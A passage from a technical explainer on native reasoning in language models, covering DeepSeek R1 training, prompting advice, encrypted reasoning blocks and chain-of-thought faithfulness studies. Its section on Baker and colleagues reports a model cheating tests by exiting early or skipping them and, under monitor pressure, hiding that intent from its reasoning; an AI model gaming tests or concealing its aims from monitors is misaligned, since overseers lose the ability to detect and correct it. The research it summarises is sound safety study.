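| 4 | "All returns have 90 days." | Approve | 1 | +1 |

Attempt 1 makes the sentence about the faulty grinder more likely and attempt 3 makes it less likely, although the sentence is equally sound in both. Attempt 4 gets the same credit as attempt 1, even though it misstates the policy.

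Training on other cases would correct most of these errors. A model that gave every return 90 days would approve refunds for customers who had merely changed their minds, and those attempts would score 0. R1-Zero trained on 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million attempts in all, and over that many attempts, reasoning that leads to right answers becomes more common. But the accuracy reward puts no such pressure on text that doesn't affect the answer, so it doesn't require the written reasoning to be complete or readable. As long as the answer is right, the model can leave out a step it can work out without writing down, switch languages, or use a private abbreviation without lowering its score.

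The penalty for moving away from the reference copy only slightly slows the drift from ordinary language. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so small changes could add up.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), can give different tokens different credit. It trains a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. DeepSeek avoided PPO because the second network requires extra memory and computation, and because the reward is hard to predict when it only comes at the end.

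### Better answers and less readable text

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end, well above the average human competitor. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%. The model's attempts also grew steadily longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Both accuracy and length jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

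DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of how to check its work. At one point in training, the model's use of the word "wait" rose sharply in passages where it re-examined its own steps. In one such passage, an intermediate version stopped mid-equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the first line. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that the right incentives are enough to produce such strategies. However, the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero's later training may have strengthened existing habits.

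The reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. DeepSeek dealt with this in R1 by adding training that acted on the text itself. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it added a language reward, equal to the number of words in the target language divided by all words in the chain of thought. The results at each stage show the effect of the changes:

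| Version | What DeepSeek had done | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuned the base model on readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| Dev2 | Added reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuned on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1 | Added reinforcement learning for general use | 79.8% | 83.3% |

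Training on the readable examples alone produced a model much weaker at math than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. Later training made up the difference. In a separate test, the language reward lowered performance slightly, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

Native reasoning can also come under pressure to look good, as it did in R1's last training stage. DeepSeek judged helpfulness from the final answer alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but it judged harmlessness from the whole response, including the reasoning. OpenAI took the opposite position on o1 in 2024, arguing that the chain of thought would be useful for monitoring only if it was not trained to follow company policies or users' preferences. How far Korbak and colleagues' point about less direct pressure applies therefore depends on the provider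 and the training stage.

### The declining value of "think step by step"

Asking a model to reason adds little once it reasons by default. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on eight models by comparing the instruction "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. Each model was asked 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, 25 times each under each instruction.

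| Model | Native reasoning | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | +4.4% (not statistically significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1% |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3% |

The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to respond for these small differences. Even when told to "answer directly", they still reason in their own channel first, so the last three rows measure what prompted steps add to that reasoning.

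Even models without native reasoning did not always benefit from the instruction. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 17.2% fewer questions right in all 25 attempts when it wrote out steps, because the steps sometimes caused errors on questions it otherwise answered reliably. Many of these models also wrote short steps when told neither to reason nor to answer directly, so the comparison with a forced direct answer overstates how much the instruction helped in ordinary use. Meincke and colleagues tested science questions without tools, and newer models have replaced all eight they tested, but their result agrees with what the providers were telling developers.

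VentureBeat reported that OpenAI advised against chain-of-thought prompts for the first o1 models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for the later o3 and o4-mini, says that requests to "think step by step" or "explain your reasoning" are unnecessary and can sometimes make results worse. It recommends trying a prompt without examples first. DeepSeek found that worked examples in the prompt consistently degraded R1's performance, so the kind of example behind ReAct's gains hurt at least one reasoning model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current models, however, still recommends examples and notes that they influence how Claude reasons about similar problems.

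The advice in 2026 covers whole procedures as well as phrases. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends describing the desired outcome and omitting step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. Older prompts often prescribed the process because earlier models needed help to stay on track, but with GPT-5.5 the same instructions can narrow the search for a solution or make the answers mechanical. One of OpenAI's sample prompts, which closely resembles the refund case, instructs the model to resolve a customer's issue, decide eligibility from the policy and account data, and return the completed actions, a message to the customer and anything that blocked progress. It doesn't require the model to give the grounds for the eligibility decision.

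Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Shihipar, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding product, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The deleted text included rules about code comments, examples of tool use and repeated instructions, so the result shows that these models need less guidance in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of prompted reasoning steps.

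Prompting for a scratchpad can now cause problems with some models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that telling the model to repeat or explain its internal reasoning in the response can trigger a refusal. Harnesses that switch models after a refusal will then use the older Claude Opus 4.8 more often. Anthropic advises developers to search their old prompts for "show-your-thinking instructions" before they move to the new model. A developer who keeps the "Thought" line from a ReAct harness could therefore get an answer from an older model, or no answer at all.

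### A scratchpad in the form of a tool

In March 2025, when native reasoning was new in its models, Anthropic recommended giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which the model could call to write down steps in the middle of a task. Like a ReAct thought, the tool only provided a place for text, but the model decided when to use it. Claude's native reasoning, which Anthropic calls extended thinking, took place before the response began. The think tool let the model stop after another tool had returned new information and consider whether it had everything it needed.

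Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service cases in which an agent talks to a customer, follows a company's policy and changes records in a database. On the airline cases, the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline requests raised the success rate from 0.370 to 0.570. Without the prompt, the tool improved the rate by much less and did about as well as extended thinking alone. On the retail cases, where the policy is simpler, the tool alone raised the rate from 0.783 to 0.812. Anthropic listed no test of the airline prompt without the tool, so part of the larger gain may have come from the examples.

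The tool also made agents more consistent. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same case, and the improvement held up to k = 5. For a shop that handles the same kind of complaint every day, consistency matters more than a single success. On SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in real software, a similar tool improved performance by 1.6% on average across 30 runs with it and 144 without. Anthropic found no improvement on tasks that needed only one tool call or had few rules to follow.

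Anthropic later added a note to the top of the same page recommending extended thinking over the think tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved and offered similar benefits with better integration and performance. Harness makers reached the same conclusion. Docker's *Think Tool* calls the tool unnecessary for models with native thinking and most useful for smaller or older ones. Text in a think tool passes through the harness as ordinary tool input and so ends up in the developer's log, but neither company bases its advice on this.

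### Carrying the reasoning from one tool call to the next

On each call, a model with native reasoning receives only what the harness sends it, as in the ReAct loop. ReAct's harness sent the earlier thoughts back with every prompt. Native reasoning arrives in a separate channel, so a harness that saves only the tool calls and answers will drop it. On the next call, the model receives the result of a lookup without the plan that led to it.

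For o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI ignored earlier reasoning even when developers sent it back. With o3 and o4-mini, it began to include some of the reasoning around tool calls in the context. OpenAI explains that this spared the model from starting again whenever a tool returned a result. This works only in the newer Responses API. The older and very widely used Chat Completions API never puts earlier reasoning back into the context.

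OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* therefore recommends the newer interface for agents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the result from that guide: on the retail cases of τ-bench, GPT-5's score rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when developers switched interfaces and passed the earlier reasoning along. The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) published a broader comparison for its M2 model:

| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning discarded |
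|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ²-bench: customer service with tools | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp: finding obscure facts online | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA: general assistant tasks | 75.7 | 67.9 |

The gap is smallest in software repair, perhaps because an agent can reread the files it has changed. A customer-service conversation preserves less of the plan. Both companies tested their own models, and MiniMax designed M2 to reason between tool calls. A model built to use its earlier reasoning may do worse without it than a model that never had any, so some of the gap may come from the disruption of removing the reasoning rather than from the reasoning's value.

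Developers often discarded the reasoning unintentionally. Willison (2025) quotes MiniMax's explanation that the Chat Completions API could not pass reasoning back, and that many applications also omitted it when using Anthropic's interface, which supported it. A harness that dropped the reasoning could lower a model's score on a customer-service test by 23 points without logging an error.

Providers have since built this into training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 with reasoning that persists across turns so that long tasks stay coherent. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest model, can call tools only through the Responses API, and developers can't turn off its reasoning. The harness still has to make sure the model's notes return to the model's context, but it no longer has to be able to read them.

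### What the scripted loop no longer had to do

ReAct and selection-inference fixed the order of the steps and limited their number in advance. These scripts compensated for what the models could not do reliably. Once models were trained to reason, they set the number of steps, recovered from mistakes and planned between actions themselves instead of relying on the scripts.

The model now sets the number of steps. R1 writes more tokens for harder problems. Anthropic calls the same behaviour adaptive thinking, where the amount of reasoning depends on the difficulty of the request and an effort level that the developer chooses. Developers used to script the reasoning, but now they mostly just choose this level. More reasoning does not always help. R1 still overthinks simple questions, and OpenAI warns that high effort can lead to needless searching when a task has conflicting instructions or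 no clear stopping point.

ReAct agents used to recover poorly from mistakes. An agent could get stuck repeating itself, and the harness could do little except stop the loop. Training a model on final answers rewards noticing a dead end, because an attempt that abandons it and finds the solution scores 1, while an attempt that persists scores 0. R1-Zero shows this behavior when it writes "wait" in its reasoning.

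Planning between actions was the last prompted step to be trained into the model. R1 could not use tools when it was released, and Claude 3.7's extended thinking took place before the response, so Anthropic offered a separate tool for reasoning partway through it. Current models reason after each tool result. GPT-6 can also continue reasoning or call other tools while an earlier tool is still running, so events no longer follow the fixed order of thought, action and observation.

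The harness still runs the tools, returns the results and keeps the log, but it regains control only when the model calls a tool or gives an answer. ReAct's harness could examine, reject or edit each thought before the next action, whereas a closed model does all its reasoning between two tool calls in one stretch on the provider's servers.

In OpenAI's example of how to combine models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which lack native reasoning, sort the order details, identify the problem and find the return policy. They pass all of this to o3-mini, which decides whether the customer may return the goods. The shop can check the earlier work against its database, but it can't read the raw reasoning behind the decision.

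### Where explicit structure still helps

Prompted steps remain useful when a model is not reasoning. Anthropic recommends them as a fallback when a developer has switched thinking off, for instance to save time or money. The option to switch it off is disappearing from top-end models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, where thinking is always on. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra can still run without reasoning.

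Fixed rules are also still useful for decisions that the developer cannot leave to the model's judgement. OpenAI reserves words such as "always" and "never" for safety rules, required output fields and actions that must not happen, and recommends stating explicitly when to stop searching and what to do when evidence is missing. A rule in a prompt guides the model but does not guarantee compliance, so for agents that handle money, Anthropic recommends that a person approve every tool call that can move it. In the refund example, the harness would hold the 180 euros until an employee approved the payment.

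Instructions to check work are another exception, though not for every model. Anthropic advises developers to tell Claude Fable 5 how and how often to verify its results on long tasks, and finds that separate agents with a fresh context tend to verify them better than the model reviewing its own work. In Anthropic's tests, telling the model to compare every progress report with actual tool results nearly eliminated invented reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. But Claude Opus 5 checks its work without being told, and instructions to verify can make it check too much.

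Finally, a developer can divide a task into separate calls. Anthropic notes that its models handle most multi-step reasoning internally, but still recommends separate calls when someone needs to inspect an intermediate result or enforce an order. One call might write a draft, a second review it and a third revise it, with a log entry for each. The shop could have one call label the complaint "fault" or "change of mind", and let ordinary code apply the 90-day or 30-day limit. The shop could then be certain that the limit followed from the logged label, but it would not know why the model had chosen that label.

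## What a provider returns in place of the raw reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return up to three things in place of the raw reasoning: a summary, an encrypted copy and a token count.

### One call, from request to reply

Suppose the shop sends the coffee grinder complaint to one of OpenAI's current models. The request contains the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a description of the order lookup. It also asks for a summary and sets an option called "store" to false, so that OpenAI does not keep the response for later calls. The model writes its reasoning and then a call to the lookup tool. OpenAI's software separates the two and returns something like this, with invented values and a simplified layout:

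```
reasoning
    summary:            "Planned to look up the order and the refund policy."
    encrypted_content:  "gAAAAAB..." (several hundred more characters)
function call
    name:               look_up_order
    arguments:          order 5512
usage
    output_tokens:      150
    reasoning_tokens:   120 (part of the 150)
```

OpenAI never returns the raw reasoning, and it returns a summary only if the developer asks for one. It now returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning by default whenever it is not storing the response. According to an earlier version of its guide *Reasoning models*, developers had to request this copy in every call.

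The format has a field for readable reasoning. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, describes it as holding the clear-text reasoning of GPT-OSS, a model family that anyone can download from OpenAI. The field was an empty list in a response that Willison (2026) printed from GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model.

Anthropic's reply has a "thinking" block with two fields. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, one holds a summary and the other, "signature", holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. On Claude 5 and later models, the summary field is empty by default, so a developer who doesn't change the setting will log an empty string where the "Thought" line used to be. Sometimes Anthropic removes part of the reasoning for safety and sends a "redacted_thinking" block, which has no readable text under any setting.

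Google's format is similar. *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, describes a "thought" step that always includes a signature, even when the model has barely reasoned, and may include a summary. The summary can be missing even when the developer has switched it on, for instance because the request was too simple.

### Why the block passes through the developer's software

After each tool call, the model needs its earlier reasoning back, as MiniMax's tests showed.

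One solution is for the provider to store the conversation. The developer then sends only an identifier with the next request, and the reasoning never leaves the provider's servers. OpenAI's Responses API does this by default, and Google also offers this option.

Some developers don't want the provider to store anything, or prefer to manage the history themselves. For them the provider uses the developer's software as storage:

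1. The provider encrypts the reasoning with a key that only it holds, and returns the block along with the tool call.
2. The harness saves the block and runs the tool.
3. The harness sends back the history, including the block, with the tool's result at the end.
4. The provider checks that the block is unchanged, decrypts it and puts the reasoning back into the model's context.

The cryptographer Green (2026) examined blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Each block's core is a random-looking string in Base64, which represents binary data with letters, digits and a few symbols. The string gets longer when the model reasons more, and sending it back with any part changed produces an error. Green concluded that the providers use authenticated encryption, which hides a message and detects tampering. OpenAI's blocks seem to follow a published format called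 Fernet, though Green says this is partly a guess. Anthropic's blocks have more parts and apparently no digital signature, although the field's name suggests one.

The tamper check stops developers from editing a thought mid-run to change what the agent does next, as Yao and colleagues could with ReAct. If a developer writes text into an empty thinking field and sends it back, Anthropic ignores the text and decrypts the signature instead. A summary has no effect either, because the model never receives it.

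On the newest models, providers also check everything that came before the block. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops a block if the developer has rewritten an earlier tool result. Anthropic's equivalent check can reject the whole request if someone has changed the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message. Leaving a block out can also cause an error. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* warns that a request to a Gemini 3 model fails if it lacks a required signature.

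Under these rules, a log may no longer show exactly what the model had in its context. It did in ReAct's loop, because the log was also the next prompt. Now the harness sends the blocks and the provider decides which of them the model gets. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6, for example, use only the reasoning from the current turn by default. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read Claude Fable 5.2's blocks, so a harness that falls back on Claude Opus 4.8 after a refusal continues without the earlier reasoning. OpenAI's response can include a list of removed blocks with a reason for each, such as "model_mismatch". A harness should save that list, because otherwise the log will contain blocks that didn't affect the decision, with no record that they were removed.

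### How long the provider keeps a copy

OpenAI stores data from the Responses API for at least 30 days by default. It also keeps logs for detecting abuse, usually for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and responses. Customers approved for "zero data retention" can keep their content out of both, with a few exceptions.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the opposite default, under which the company doesn't retain conversation content. But its Fable and Mythos models require 30 days of retention. Anthropic may also keep a conversation for up to two years if an automated safety system flags it.

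| Provider | Raw reasoning | Summary | Encrypted block | Provider's storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not returned | On request | Returned when OpenAI isn't storing the response | At least 30 days by default; none of the response if "store" is false; separate abuse logs for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Not returned | On request with Claude 5 and later | In every thinking block | None by default; 30 days for Fable and Mythos; up to two years for flagged content |
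| Google | Not returned | On request | In every thought step | Google's servers hold the conversation, unless the developer manages it |
| An open-weight model on the shop's own machines | Plain text | None, unless the shop has one written | Not needed | None; the shop decides what to keep |

The shop's accountants query the refund after two months, when all of the 30-day periods would have passed, although OpenAI may store the data longer because its period is "at least" 30 days. Even while the data exists, the shop has no guarantee under these retention rules of getting a readable copy of the reasoning.

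### Why providers withhold the text

When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it gave several reasons for hiding the chain of thought, including competitive advantage, user experience and the chance to monitor the model's reasoning.

The commercial reason for withholding raw reasoning is that competitors could use it to copy the model. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and reasoning text is especially useful for it because it contains the steps as well as the result. DeepSeek fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on examples produced with R1, and the model solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of that size by reinforcement learning, as it had R1-Zero, the model solved 47.0%. A competitor with enough of a leading model's raw reasoning could thus get better results from a small model than by repeating the expensive reinforcement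 learning. OpenAI removes blocks when the model family or account changes, and describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation".

Providers also want to keep unsuitable content away from users. Reasoning that nobody has trained to be polite or safe can contain insults, dangerous instructions or plans that the model then rejects. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it did not want to make an "unaligned chain of thought" directly visible to users. A summary lets the provider filter such content. According to the *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the company trained o1's summarizer to avoid disallowed content, so some omissions from the summary are intentional.

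The remaining argument is that if customers could read the reasoning, they would complain about it, and the provider would be tempted to train the model to write more acceptable thoughts. The reasoning might then look better without the model's behaviour improving, and it would be less useful for catching misconduct.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, tested what such training does in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied a reasoning model as it was trained to write software and rewarded for passing tests. The model found two ways to cheat on nearly any task. It could exit the program with a success code before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that caused the tests to be skipped. It often stated these plans in its reasoning.

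The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for the cheating. It caught 95% of cases when it read the reasoning as well as the actions, and 60% when it had only the actions and outputs. This is good evidence that raw reasoning adds information to a log of actions, at least for a model that has had no incentive to conceal anything.

Baker and colleagues then made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward, so that an attempt lost reward if its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. A small amount of this pressure helped. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing about its intention, so the monitor no longer detected the cheating. Training made this silent cheating more common because, under the reward mechanism described in the previous section, those attempts kept their reward. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers accept a "monitorability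 tax", which means forgoing some improvement in behaviour by avoiding strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

Critics object that providers present a commercial decision and a safety decision as one. Willison, responding to o1 in 2024, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on the reasoning. He called the policy a step backwards for developers, who need to know how a model evaluated their prompts. The providers' wording makes the motives hard to separate. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users get only summaries "for safety", while the company's current guide mentions distillation. Anthropic cites "preventing misuse", which could cover both motives.

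Baker and colleagues' experiment gives a reason not to penalise a model's thoughts, but a provider can show those thoughts without penalising them. When OpenAI released GPT-OSS in 2025, it let developers read the raw reasoning, reported that it had not trained the chain of thought directly, and advised developers not to show it to their users. Showing the reasoning may still tempt a provider to train it. DeepSeek publishes R1's reasoning and also trained that reasoning to be readable and harmless.

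The concern about unsuitable content is a stronger reason to keep raw reasoning off the customer's screen than to keep it out of the shop's private log. It still applies somewhat to the log, because anyone can open a developer account, including people looking for dangerous instructions that a model considers in its reasoning but leaves out of its answer. For an ordinary shop with a refund agent, though, the main obstacle is that the provider cannot share the raw reasoning with the shop without risking that the provider's competitors get it too.

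### A log entry that nobody at the shop can use

With a scratchpad, the shop could search a year of refunds for the word "faulty" and read every case in which the agent had relied on a defect. It can't search encrypted blocks this way. Modern encryption also mixes in a fresh random value each time, so identical chains of thought produce different strings, and the shop can't compare the blocks to find cases the agent decided on the same grounds.

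Redaction is just as difficult. Suppose the customer asks the shop to erase her address. The shop can find it in the messages and the order lookup results, but can't tell whether the model repeated it in its reasoning. The provider would reject an edited reasoning block, so the shop has to either delete the whole block or keep it unchanged. If the conversation is still running on one of the newest models, removing the address from an earlier tool result can also invalidate the reasoning blocks that follow it.

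The risk increases when developers share their logs, for example to report a bug. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in 315,320 encrypted blocks from public repositories. A developer who checks a log for secrets before publishing it should therefore remove the encrypted blocks as well as any readable secrets.

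Finally, with an encrypted block, the customer and the shop can only argue about the outcome, because they cannot see the agent's reasons. If the agent had refused the refund because it mistook "sometimes it stops" for a complaint about noise, a scratchpad would have shown the misreading. The customer could then have pointed to her own words, and the shop could have corrected the decision.

### A summary without the original

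How much a summary reveals depends on the task and on the software that writes it. Anthropic illustrates its format with a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary includes all three divisions and the result, 21, so a reader could check the whole calculation. OpenAI's example asks for the capital of France. The model's answer is six words long, while the summary has more than 70 words about keeping the answer brief and perhaps adding a hint of Parisian charm.

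Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but it gives no figure for how much they lose. Measuring the loss would require both texts, and in normal use only the provider has both. The shop knows the number of reasoning tokens, so it could work out the summary's relative length. If the model wrote 180 tokens and the summary has 12, the summary is about a fifteenth as long. The shop still couldn't tell from that ratio whether the missing part was repetition or the sentence about the faulty grinder.

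Summaries are also easy to mistake for the model's own words because they are often in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question"). In Anthropic's case, a different model writes them, so an error in the summary may come from the summarizer, and the summary may look sensible even when the reasoning was muddled.

Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, telling the user what the agent has found and what it will do next. The developer receives summaries of these updates, as with the reasoning. If the developer has turned on summaries, both arrive in the same format with nothing to distinguish them, so an auditor could take an update written for the user as evidence of how the model reached a decision. Anthropic is testing a setting that returns only the updates as readable text, which avoids the confusion but hides the summarized reasoning.

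### A bill for hidden tokens

All three providers charge for the full reasoning, including the parts they don't return. Omitting Anthropic's summary makes the answer appear sooner but costs the same. In a sample response from OpenAI, the developer paid for 1,186 output tokens but received only 162 readable ones, because the other 1,024 were reasoning. Google counts reasoning tokens separately from the answer, and its sample response lists 297 tokens of reasoning and 171 of output.

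Developers have to take these numbers on trust. If a provider overstated the reasoning in OpenAI's example by 20%, it would add about 205 tokens and raise the charge for output by 17% without changing the answer. The size of the encrypted block is a rough check on the count, because the block grows with the reasoning, but the provider produces both. Sometimes the count is missing. In *Batch Prediction*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned a thought signature with every response but no count of thinking tokens, so the developer's software could not stop when it reached its budget.

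*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check the count without publishing the reasoning. The provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and builds a hash tree from the fingerprints. A hash is a short code that changes if its input changes. The tree combines these codes in groups, level by level, until a single code, the root, represents all of them. Once the provider has handed over the root, it can't add or swap tokens without being caught.

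An outside auditor then picks a few entries in the tree and asks the provider to prove that they belong to it. In a tree that combines codes in pairs and has 1,024 entries, the proof for one entry needs only ten other codes, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The auditor also tests whether the sampled fingerprints fit the surrounding reasoning and the final answer, since a dishonest provider could otherwise fill the tree with random words. In the researchers' experiments, the audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts.

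The method works only if the provider agrees to build the tree and admit an auditor. It also can't detect waste. A model that actually writes 1,000 unnecessary tokens about a coffee grinder would pass the audit, because the count would be correct.

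## Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

Anyone who reads "a grinder that stops is faulty, so the 90-day rule applies" in the shop's old log will probably take that sentence as the reason for the refund. Researchers often make the same assumption. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and found that almost a quarter treated it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, the share was 38%.

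The assumption matters just as much for native reasoning. If a provider returned the raw reasoning in full, the shop would still have to find out whether that text reflected what produced the answer.

### Three ways a stated reason can mislead

Written reasoning is unfaithful when it does not reflect what produced the answer. This can happen in several ways, and each needs its own test:

| Failure | What it would mean in the refund case | How researchers test for it |
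|---|---|---|
| A cause left out | The customer's annoyance made approval more likely, but the thought mentions only the fault | Add or remove the suspected cause, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Steps that played no part | The model counted 41 days, but would have approved the refund whatever number it had written | Change or delete the step and see whether the answer changes |
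| A reason invented afterwards | The model had settled on approval when it read the message, and then wrote a justification | Find out whether the answer was already fixed before the model wrote the reasoning |

All three would leave the same thought in the log, and they can occur together. Lanham, Chen and colleagues point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that a reason written afterwards may still be accurate, so its lateness is grounds for doubt but not proof that it is wrong.

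Nobody can yet read a network's full computation and compare it with the written reasoning, so researchers alter the question, the written steps, or the network's internal values and observe the effect on the answer.

### Causes that prompted steps left out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a cue to the prompt to bias the model's answer, then checked whether the written steps mentioned it. In one test, the correct option in every worked example was "A". In another, the user suggested an answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answers followed the cue while its chain of thought gave a different explanation. Turpin and colleagues also found reasoning that justified answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning that bias.

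Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, repeated both tests with a different model and different questions. The "always A" pattern lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, versus 4.7 in the original study, but the figures are hard to compare because half of the new question sets had only two options.

The other test had a much larger effect. The researchers added to each question a remark in which the user named a wrong option and said they were curious what the model thought. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with a chain of thought, but by only 16.6 points when the model saw worked examples and answered without writing any steps, so the steps did not protect the model from the suggestion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention either bias in the reasoning they read.

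A harness log would contain the user's remark, because the remark was part of the prompt. But on roughly one question in five, the log would also contain a plausible argument for a wrong answer, with nothing to connect that answer to the remark.

### Steps the model did not need

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the steps affected the answer. A model with 175 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, usually after three to six sentences of reasoning. The researchers then interfered with those sentences in four ways:

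- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left.
- They replaced one sentence with a version that contained a mistake, and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- They had a language model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and let the original model continue.

In one example, a written step clearly affected the answer. The question was what percentage of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The correct answer was 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

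This was far from typical. The last two columns below show how often the interference changed the answer, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Effect of cutting the steps | Effect of adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA: algebra | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA: logic | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
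| HellaSwag: completing a text | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA: elementary science | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy: elementary science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the three easiest sets of science questions, the model gave the same answer with and without its chain of thought more than 90% of the time. On the algebra questions, the chain of thought changed its answer more than 60% of the time. How much the reasoning improved accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used it. Reasoning raised accuracy on the logic questions by one point, yet the model's answers depended on it more there than on any other set except algebra.

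Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, as in Wei and colleagues' earlier test. Rewording the steps barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the wording did not contain a hidden code.

Larger models relied less on their written steps. In seven of the eight collections, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a more capable model often knows the answer before it reasons. If so, a scratchpad becomes weaker evidence of what produced the answer when a team switches to a more capable model, even though the log looks the same.

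### Answering the parts separately

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried to make the answer depend on the written steps by splitting each question into smaller ones. For example, the question of whether one band formed before another becomes questions about when each band formed. In one version, the model wrote and answered these sub-questions in a single context. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a fresh context that did not include the original question, then combined the answers in a final call.

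| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a corrupted step | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Having the model answer sub-questions in one context made its final answer depend far more on the written steps, but also made it more susceptible to the user's suggestion. So even when a test shows that the steps affect the answer, they may leave out other influences on it. Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts helped with both problems but lowered accuracy by about four points.

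The separation works for the same reason as in selection-inference, where the inference call never received the question. For example, a shop could use one call only to determine whether a coffee grinder that sometimes stops is faulty. The customer's tone could not affect that answer, because the call would not include her message. But the call that makes the final decision could still disregard the answer, and the wording of the sub-question might favour one outcome.

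### Whether ReAct's thoughts led to its actions

In an agent's log, each thought appears directly above an action, so readers may also assume that the thought produced the action. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati examined this assumption in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, using the same household text game as Yao and colleagues. They rewrote the thoughts in the worked examples at the start of the prompt. One version reversed the order of the parts within each thought, and another replaced the thoughts with a stock prompting phrase unrelated to the task.

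| Model | Chores completed with the original thoughts | With the parts reversed | With the stock phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 30% |
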